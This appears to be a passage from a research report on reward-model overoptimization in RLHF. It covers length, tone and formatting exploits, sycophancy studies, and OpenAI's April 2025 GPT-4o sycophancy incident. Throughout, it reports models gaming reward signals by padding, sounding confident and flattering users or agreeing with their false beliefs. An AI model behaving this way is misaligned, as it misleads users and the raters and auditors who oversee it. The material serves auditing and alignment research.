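Suppose the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 150. Best-of-6 already achieves three-quarters of the maximum gain. The gain falls back to that level only at an n of about 22,000 and disappears entirely at about 24 million draws per prompt. An auditor might see only a plateau across the values of n that are practical for a product. The gain from reinforcement learning declines more gently relative to its peak, but a long run can reach a much larger KL divergence.

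Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, which is too few to rule out that more capable models exploit a reward model faster.

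Given these results, the point at which the 2020 reward model's scores stopped being useful is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was small by later standards, with 1.3 billion parameters and 47,000 comparisons. The general shape of the curve, a rise and then a fall, has held up better.

### Fresh ratings between rounds

Gao and colleagues found that the smaller reward models' scores kept rising, eventually roughly in proportion to d, while the gold score leveled off and fell. They compared this rise in scores with similar growth reported by Bai and colleagues, who trained a helpful and harmless assistant in 2022.

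Bai and colleagues' work is also their source for a remedy, which is to collect human feedback on the current model's outputs at regular intervals and train a new reward model on it. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

At the distance where a single run would peak, two rounds would increase the gain by 69%, and four would more than double it. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

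Re-rating also depends on the new labels being right. New ratings can stop a model from writing like the gymnastics summary, but they can't stop it from inventing details that raters overlook.

### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues write that optimization can go wrong because the reward model doesn't match the labels or because the labels don't match what people really want. Their experiments capture only the first problem. They illustrate the second with an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

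The substitute may also miss some errors of the first kind because, as the researchers point out, reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, and theirs all came from the GPT-3 family. The difference in size may distort the results in the other direction. The smallest reward models had about one two-thousandth of the gold model's parameters, and a developer who uses a much larger reward model may see a later and gentler decline. The curves are therefore much more useful for comparing reward models than for predicting the n at which people will start to prefer other outputs.

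Coste, Anwar and colleagues soon repeated the method with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project by Dubois and colleagues that also supplied the prompts and a set of human preference labels. Coste and colleagues describe the evidence of overoptimization in many earlier RLHF papers, including those of Stiennon and Dubois, as anecdotal. This is a little harsh on Stiennon and colleagues, who deliberately varied the strength of optimization and had people rate the results, although they published the curve for only one reward model and one task.

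Coste and colleagues scored each output with five reward models instead of one. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, removed any visible overoptimization in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty. Their largest experiment covered 1,000 prompts, so the gold model scored 12.5 million answers. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Human raters spending ten minutes on each answer would need about two million hours.

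To make the labels more realistic, Coste and colleagues made a quarter of them wrong, because human raters often disagree about that much. By the gold model's measure, the advantage of the combined scores over a single reward model then grew from about 30% to about 75%. But this noise simulates occasional mistakes by raters, not a bias they all share, such as being impressed by a confident tone. The five reward models learned from identical labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, so a consistent human mistake would affect all five and would not cause their scores to diverge.

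### A recent case with both kinds of rating

Researchers have also checked newer models against human judgments, on a smaller scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score the questions a language model asks when it peer-reviews a research paper. The reward model gives a question one point each for demanding real thought, being backed by specific evidence, and engaging with the paper's content, for a total from 0 to 3. Its predictions matched held-out human annotations about 72% of the time.

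They then drew 16 questions for each of 300 prompts from GPT-5 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro and selected by reward score:

| n | GPT-5, average score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 2.13 | 1.77 |

Annotators checked whether the scores matched the quality of these questions. Sharma and colleagues publish selected examples but not the average human rating of the top-scoring questions, which would be the most useful number. In a separate blind evaluation, people gave questions by human reviewers an average of only 1.57. If the scores are right, both models ask better questions than human reviewers when they use best-of-16 sampling. That may be true, but a reward model that scores questions too high would produce the same result, and a few selected examples can't show which explanation is correct.

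The score has only four possible values, which limits the damage. Many of the 16 questions will tie for first place, and once a batch contains a question that scores 3, the maximum, drawing more cannot find a higher score. As n grows, the winner becomes a random draw from all the questions that score 3, and the share of bad winners approaches the share of undeserved 3s among them. If the score had no ceiling, a larger n would keep favoring the most overrated outputs.

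Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to train a model of their own by reinforcement learning, and for this one they report human averages. Four expert annotators, who did not know where each question came from, rated questions on more than 100 papers:

| Source of the questions | Human rating | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| IntelliAsk, after reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.55 |
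| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.51 |

IntelliAsk's starting model had a reward score of 0.28. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled that score, and people rated the result slightly higher than the reward model did. Human and reward-model ratings differed by about 0.1 for each of the three models, although only IntelliAsk had trained against this reward model. Raters found no sign of overoptimization in this case.

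With only about a hundred papers, the study cannot rule out a small effect, because a difference of 0.1 is about one standard error. The annotators were all authors on the study. They had helped define what counts as a good question, and the reward model had learned from their annotations, so the annotators and the model could agree even where both are wrong.

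## Length and style exploits

Outputs usually become longer during RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) cite six earlier studies that reported this, and write that researchers had largely dismissed the increase as an artifact of PPO. A longer summary of the beach post may score higher because it mentions the bicycle ride, which a reader would want to know about, or because it says twice that the man is nervous. An auditor who finds that the selected outputs are longer has to check whether the extra words made them better.

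### Controlling for length

Suppose raters compare 250 selected summaries with unselected summaries of the same posts, and the results depend on length as follows:

| Length of the selected summary | Pairs | Raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the other's | 150 | 80% |
| Equal | 75 | 60% |
| Two-thirds of the other's | 25 | 36% |

The selected summaries win 174 of the 250 comparisons, or 69.6%. The simplest way to control for length is matching, where the auditor looks only at pairs of equal length. Among those pairs, the win rate is 60%. But matching discards 175 judgments, so the standard error rises from 2.9 to 5.7 percentage points.

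Regression uses all the pairs. It models the probability that a rater picks the selected summary as

$$\sigma(q + \gamma \ell)$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, q the advantage of the selected summary at equal length, and γ the effect of length. The table above gives q = 0.41 and γ = 2.42. Setting ℓ to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 60%, as matching did, but with a standard error of only about 4 points. The regression assumes that a given length ratio always changes the odds by the same factor. If almost all of the selected outputs are much longer than the others, the length-controlled win rate is mostly an extrapolation.

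Length accounts for about 10 points of the original win rate in this example. Raters preferred longer summaries too, so this doesn't show that the reward model made a mistake. The auditor can check the reward model by fitting the same regression to its choices between the same summaries. If γ is larger for the reward model than for the raters, the model favors length more than they do.

The auditor can also ask raters about separate qualities. If longer summaries cover more of the post and are just as accurate, the extra length is probably useful. However, raters find it hard to keep such judgments apart. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed people some outputs that answered a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, though neither error depends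 on the prompt. Overall ratings also followed a list of errors more closely when people checked for those errors first. An auditor should therefore collect overall ratings from one group and ratings of separate qualities from another.

### Length in the Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by using only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but their RLHF models still learned to write longer ones. In a regression like the one above, controlling for length lowered raters' preference for the models over the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. Even with this adjustment, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a same-sized model trained only to imitate human examples.

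Another of their tests shows that the reward model itself is biased against improvements that shorten a summary. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and then other people and the reward model compared each edited summary with the original. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time.

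This is better evidence of a length bias than the regression, because the shortened summaries were meant to be better. The bias is much smaller on ordinary pairs. When both summaries came from the larger RLHF model, raters picked the longer one 56% of the time, and the two reward models picked it 60% and 62% of the time. A bias this small could still matter under strong optimization.

A larger reward model did not reliably fix the problem. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs consisting of a post's title and the same title written twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58% of the time.

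### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO on three sets of preference data. The first contains human comparisons from Nakano and colleagues' web-search project. The second contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes determine which answer counts as better. The third, RLCD, contains dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse reply.

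To separate length from other improvements, they sorted outputs into groups that differed by no more than 20 tokens. They measured how much the reward score rose within each group, took a weighted average of these increases, and divided it by the total rise. They also trained models with a reward that ignored content completely:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when the output has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for the web-search questions. An AI judge that simulates human preferences then compared each trained model's outputs with those of the original model:

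| | Web-search questions | Stack Exchange | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the normal reward model (AI judge) | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward (AI judge) | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On the web-search questions, longer answers accounted for all but 2% of the gain in score. The 2% is not very precise, because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share not explained by length was 15%, although the total gain was much smaller. On Stack Exchange, outputs were already close to the length limit before training, which left less room to gain from length.

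These shares describe the reward score, not what people would have thought of the outputs. The win rates are a closer measure of human opinion, but Singhal and colleagues warn that their AI judge may itself prefer longer outputs. If it does, it would favor both trained models, and their similar win rates would be weaker evidence of how people would compare them.

The length-only reward also changed more than length. On the web-search questions, picking the longest of eight outputs from the original model gave longer answers than the length-only reward did (141 tokens on average instead of 118), but they won only 48% of the time. The length-only model also did worse without the KL penalty, winning 53% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. A reward for length can therefore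 improve answers when something else keeps the model from padding them.

The reward model trained on the web-search comparisons seems to have learned little apart from length. Within a batch of outputs, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. With the dialogue data, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, so balanced data evidently doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward model.

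Longer outputs remain common in newer models. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO, and their average output grew from about 140 to about 340 tokens. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred these outputs to the original models' 55% to 56% of the time. The researchers also tried seven methods meant to reduce reward model exploitation. All seven produced shorter outputs than ordinary PPO, at 157 to 271 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred them more often, with win rates of 57% to 67%. The methods changed more than length, but outputs didn't need the extra length for GPT-4o to prefer them.

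### A confident tone

Most raters can see that an answer is long, even if they don't mind the length. A confident tone can do more harm than length because it makes raters less likely to notice other faults.

Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They used prompts that asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the outputs, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals, was:

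| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, although the researchers found the most there. If the researchers were right, crowdworkers reported factual errors at less than a tenth of the true rate in assertive outputs and at more than half the true rate in cautious ones. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of the prompt, which crowdworkers marked in 2.6% of assertive outputs and researchers marked in 19.3%.

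The researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each tone, so the 24.6% figure has a standard error of about 6 points. That is too imprecise to show that an assertive tone makes models less accurate. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive outputs is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, since they knew what the experiment was about.

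The researchers found fewer factual errors in outputs with complex language (18.6%) than in those with simple language (25.0%), while crowdworkers found about the same number in both. Complex language therefore isn't always a way to hide mistakes.

Raters also gave assertive outputs higher overall ratings. The correlation between perceived assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They consider this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

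Raters in a relabeling audit could miss a confidently worded error just as they might miss the invented kiss in the polished summary.

### Stock openings

When asked to sound authoritative about making sloe gin, Llama 2 began with "Ah, sloe gin!" and then "As a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, I'd be delighted to guide you". A phrase like this does little harm in one answer, and a reward model may score it slightly higher just because raters liked friendly answers.

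Optimization can make a phrase very common if it raises the reward score. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs start with a certain phrase, which raises the score by half a standard deviation but makes no other difference. If scores are otherwise normally distributed, the phrase appears in about 13% of best-of-64 winners. The effect of RLHF can be much larger. If the phrase adds 0.25 points and β is 0.05, as in the final runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the theoretical solution multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.25/0.05), or 148, which raises its share of outputs from 5% to 89%. Real training runs usually stop before reaching this solution, but a small, consistent bonus can still lead a model to start most of its answers the same way.

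Raters who judge one or two answers at a time can't see this repetition. An auditor should therefore compare how often common phrases appear in the optimized outputs and in the original model's outputs. If a phrase has become much more common, the auditor can remove it from some outputs and check whether the reward score falls more than the human ratings do.

### Formatting and emojis in Chatbot Arena

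The largest collection of human votes on style comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. These votes show what users reward when they judge quickly and choose their own questions, but they are not an audit of a particular reward model.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), the site's researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a way to control its rankings for style. They added four features to the statistical model behind the ranking: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so an answer of 520 tokens counts as only slightly longer than one of 500 (0.02), while an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20 (0.33).

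Length had by far the largest effect. With all four features controlled for, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first.

The new ranking doesn't necessarily measure substance. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, which looked at some of the votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noted that GPT-4o-mini often used lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so if Claude lost votes because it refused, the regression may attribute some of those losses to length and rank Claude too high. Li and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression can't separate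 the effects of length and quality on the vote.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) also controlled for emojis and tone in Arena's ranking. People still cast the votes, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, classified the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

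The experimental Maverick caused a dispute in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, it ranked second on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Meta released the official version, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said it would update its own policies.

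LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reported. Meta called the experimental model "chat optimized" and said that it often tries out different versions. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure how many votes the experimental model gained from its emojis. Still, that model's high rank came directly from human votes, without a reward model.

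### Exploits or preferences

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call an exploit. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative, and worry mainly that PPO did little to raise the score except lengthen answers. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer outputs only until repetition became a problem, which suggests that people don't reward length for its own sake.

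Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of news summaries shows that controlling for length can overcorrect. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 points out of 7, and the highlights published with it 5.54. The first three sentences were about 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowered their rating to 5.68, removing about four-fifths of the gap. The researchers then read 20 cases in which raters had preferred the three sentences by at least 3 points. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point of the article, and in 10, they contained information that was not in the article. The raters had good reasons for their choices, but the length adjustment treats a missing key point as a mere difference in word count.

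There is also good evidence that some of the length was useless. On the web-search questions, Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, which cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128. The AI judge still preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, essentially a tie. If the judge is biased towards length, this result is more convincing. The same change worked less well for dialogue, where the shorter replies won only 41% of the time.

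AI judges can't settle the question on their own, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between their preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. Human votes show which answers users liked, but not whether those answers were correct or useful to them. Li and colleagues therefore planned randomized trials of length and formatting.

Whether a longer summary should win also depends on what the developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues told raters to look first at whether a summary captured the essence of the post, and listed conciseness fifth out of six criteria. Under those instructions, a longer summary that covers more should often win. A developer who wants summaries for a phone screen could reasonably call the same summary too long.

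High ratings for a confident tone are harder to defend as a preference. Users may enjoy the tone, but the crowdworkers who missed factual errors in assertive outputs had been asked to find them, so their ratings were wrong by the standard they had been given.

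## Sycophancy exploits

A sycophantic model gives answers that people approve of, even when they are inaccurate. Suppose a user tells a language model that the sun looks yellow from space and asks for a comment. The sun looks white from there, but a sycophantic model agrees with the user and adds a fluent paragraph about surface temperature. Optimization makes such replies more common if raters tend to choose them.

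Raters have more trouble detecting sycophancy than padding. Any rater can see that an answer is long, but a rater has to know the sun's color to see that a reply agreeing with the user's mistake about it is wrong. Raters who share the user's belief will think the reply is correct, and those who don't know have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Even a rater who knows the facts sees only one version of the prompt, so they can't tell whether a model that praises an essay would have praised it if the user had claimed to dislike it.

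Researchers can detect sycophancy without knowing the correct answer by changing the prompt and comparing the replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Anthropic's Claude 2 called an argument that the sun looks white from space "a strong scientific argument" when the user claimed to like it, but wrote that it "rests on a flawed premise" when the user claimed to dislike it.

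In another test, the user questioned correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 then wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4, which did best, did so on 42%. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often used the wrong name in their analysis, although each could name the real poet when asked. The researchers call tailored praise "feedback sycophancy", giving in to a suggested answer "answer sycophancy", and repeating a user's mistake "mimicry sycophancy".

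### Agreement in the training data

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of their sycophancy in that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public data set in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression using these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

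Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of a crowdworker's choice, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which turns an even choice into 56 to 44.

The regression relies on GPT-4 to judge which reply is more truthful. When GPT-4 makes the same mistake as the user, it marks the reply that agrees with the user as more truthful, and the regression may then attribute a choice to truthfulness when it was due to agreement.

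### Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 learned helpfulness partly from the HH-RLHF judgments and harmlessness from an AI's judgments. Sharma and colleagues drew 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used this reward model for best-of-n sampling with n from 1 to 32. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew.

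The researchers also tested the same reward model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asks for an honest reply and the assistant promises one. Best-of-n sampling with this prompted version consistently left less sycophancy than sampling with the ordinary version. The ordinary version had therefore passed over less sycophantic replies that the same model scored higher when prompted for honesty.

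Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In a separate run with a 52-billion-parameter model and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. A reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, but Claude 2's reward model did not.

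Mimicry sycophancy thus fell under best-of-n sampling but rose under reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce such mixed results. The researchers collected many prompts that contain a user's mistaken belief. They had a language model write 64 replies to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

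Suppose agreeing with a user's false belief scores higher than disagreeing on 35% of prompts. Very strong selection then makes the model agree on nearly all of these prompts and almost none of the rest, or about 35% of the time overall. This is an improvement for a model that started at 50% and a decline for one that started at 20%. In both cases, the model now agrees almost every time on about a third of the prompts. An auditor who reports only the average would miss this, and should also check whether the model fails repeatedly on the same prompts.

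The example assumes that the kind of reply with the higher average score also has the highest individual scores, which need not be true. Compared with drawing a single reply, best-of-n sampling with n = 64 makes a reply at the 99th percentile of scores 34 times as likely, but one at the 90th percentile only a twelfth as likely. It can therefore select an exceptionally polished agreeing reply on a prompt where agreement usually scores lower.

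Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β), the multiplier in the theoretical solution described earlier, over the agreeing replies and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, and the correction then subtracts

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

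from the score of every agreeing reply. If agreeing replies score just like correcting ones plus 0.3 points, λ is 0.3. The difficulty is that the correction applies only to prompts with a false belief, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested it in training.

### The test on 266 misconceptions

These results show how optimization affected sycophancy, but not whether raters would have noticed it. To find out, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers, and from a podcast about dubious health advice. GPT-4 wrote the others, and one of the researchers checked them. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" is on the easiest level, and the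 claim that the sun is yellow is on the hardest.

In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers compared a sycophantic reply, which argues for the misconception, with a bare correction such as "That seems wrong to me" and with a helpful correction that explains the mistake. The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest level the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

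The 95% is weak evidence about sycophancy, because it comes from comparing a full paragraph with one sentence that explains nothing. The 45% comes from a fairer comparison, but its standard error is about 9 percentage points because each level has only about 33 misconceptions.

The researchers then drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and selected the one that the reward model scored highest. On the hardest level, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. With an oracle, which always picks a truthful reply if there is one, the figure was about 25%. So for about a quarter of these misconceptions, the model never wrote a truthful reply for any reward model to select. For about half, it wrote at least one, but the reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher. Across all levels, selection reduced sycophancy, and the version of the reward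 model prompted for truthfulness reduced it somewhat more.

Crowdworkers who had passed a screening compared the sycophantic replies with the helpful corrections. Five people judged each pair, which gave 1,330 judgments. They received minimal instructions, which were to read the prompt and both replies and choose the better reply without checking facts elsewhere. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the difficulty rose.

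Majority votes can help, but only when each rater is more likely than not to choose the correction. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing it, the majority does so 84% of the time. If a misconception is so plausible that each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority chooses the correction 32% of the time.

The main limitation of the experiment is that the researchers got the sycophantic replies by telling the model that its goal was "to deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements", and then keeping the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. They don't describe any such selection for the corrections. The results therefore suggest how often people and reward models would accept a skillful falsehood from a model, but not how often models write one without being told to.

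The experiment also doesn't show whether crowdworkers favored agreement with the user or were persuaded by the false answer, because the user in every prompt already holds the misconception. A crowdworker who chose the false paragraph about the sun may not have cared what the user believed. The crowdworkers weren't the users, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their judgments more reliable. Many of these claims are easy to look up, so an audit that lets raters check facts should do better.

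Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions may be true. They sorted the statements by how likely Claude 2 considered them to be true, so any true ones would tend to land on the hardest level, where the results look worst. That level includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which is at least debatable. They call the list a proof of concept and recommend a larger one with more thorough fact-checking.

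### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Without any deliberately deceptive prompts, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

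OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, to memory and to the freshness of the data, this had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

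The update passed most of its checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed test sets for things like mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Some expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model before release, reported that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

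The A/B tests were a weak check on this update. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its metrics for such tests, and the update had just added the same signal to training. A model that had learned to earn users' approval would likely do well when users judged it, whether or not its replies were good for them.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight and to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

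### User approval and raters' judgments

The incident is evidence about user approval, which differs from the judgment of paid raters, so it does not prove that human feedback in general makes models sycophantic, as is sometimes claimed. A user who gives a thumbs-up usually wrote the prompt, may hold the belief in question and may want reassurance. Users also choose when to vote, follow no instructions, and usually see only one reply. A paid rater typically compares two replies to somebody else's prompt, using written criteria that can put accuracy first.

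Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes paid raters re-rating the new model's replies, so the incident doesn't show whether a relabeling audit would have caught the problem. OpenAI also doesn't say where its main reward signal came from. If it came largely from paid raters' judgments, the incident would suggest that these judgments restrained sycophancy.

Users are likely to be poor judges of agreement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule about triples of numbers with the help of a chatbot. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed, even though 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the true rule. Of the people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used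 an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. Confidence in the ordinary chatbot group grew about as much as it did among people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

The experiment didn't ask people to rate the chatbot, but Batista and Griffiths cite two 2025 studies that collected users' opinions of sycophantic models. In one, users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. In the other, users trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. People who have become more certain of a wrong belief have no obvious reason to rate the reply poorly.

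Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. That person always holds the misconception expressed in the prompt, while an independent rater only sometimes shares it. The conjecture is plausible but they did not test it, though it would be easy to test by having prompt writers and outsiders judge the same pairs of replies.

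### Where preference data rewards agreement

Agreement is often the right reply, as when a user correctly says that the sun looks white from space. The regression on HH-RLHF did not separate such cases from agreement with false beliefs, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge how valid each user's claims were and how strongly each reply endorsed them. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The language model's judgments matched human judgments in about 92% of test cases.

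They applied this to three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers who judged as if they were the user. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. The first column of figures is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The remaining columns cover inappropriate agreement:

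| Data set | Difference in agreeableness | Only the preferred reply agrees inappropriately | Only the rejected reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | 6.6% | 6.5% |

People preferred more agreeable replies, but much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. They also tended to reject replies that contradicted such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data are only weak evidence that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

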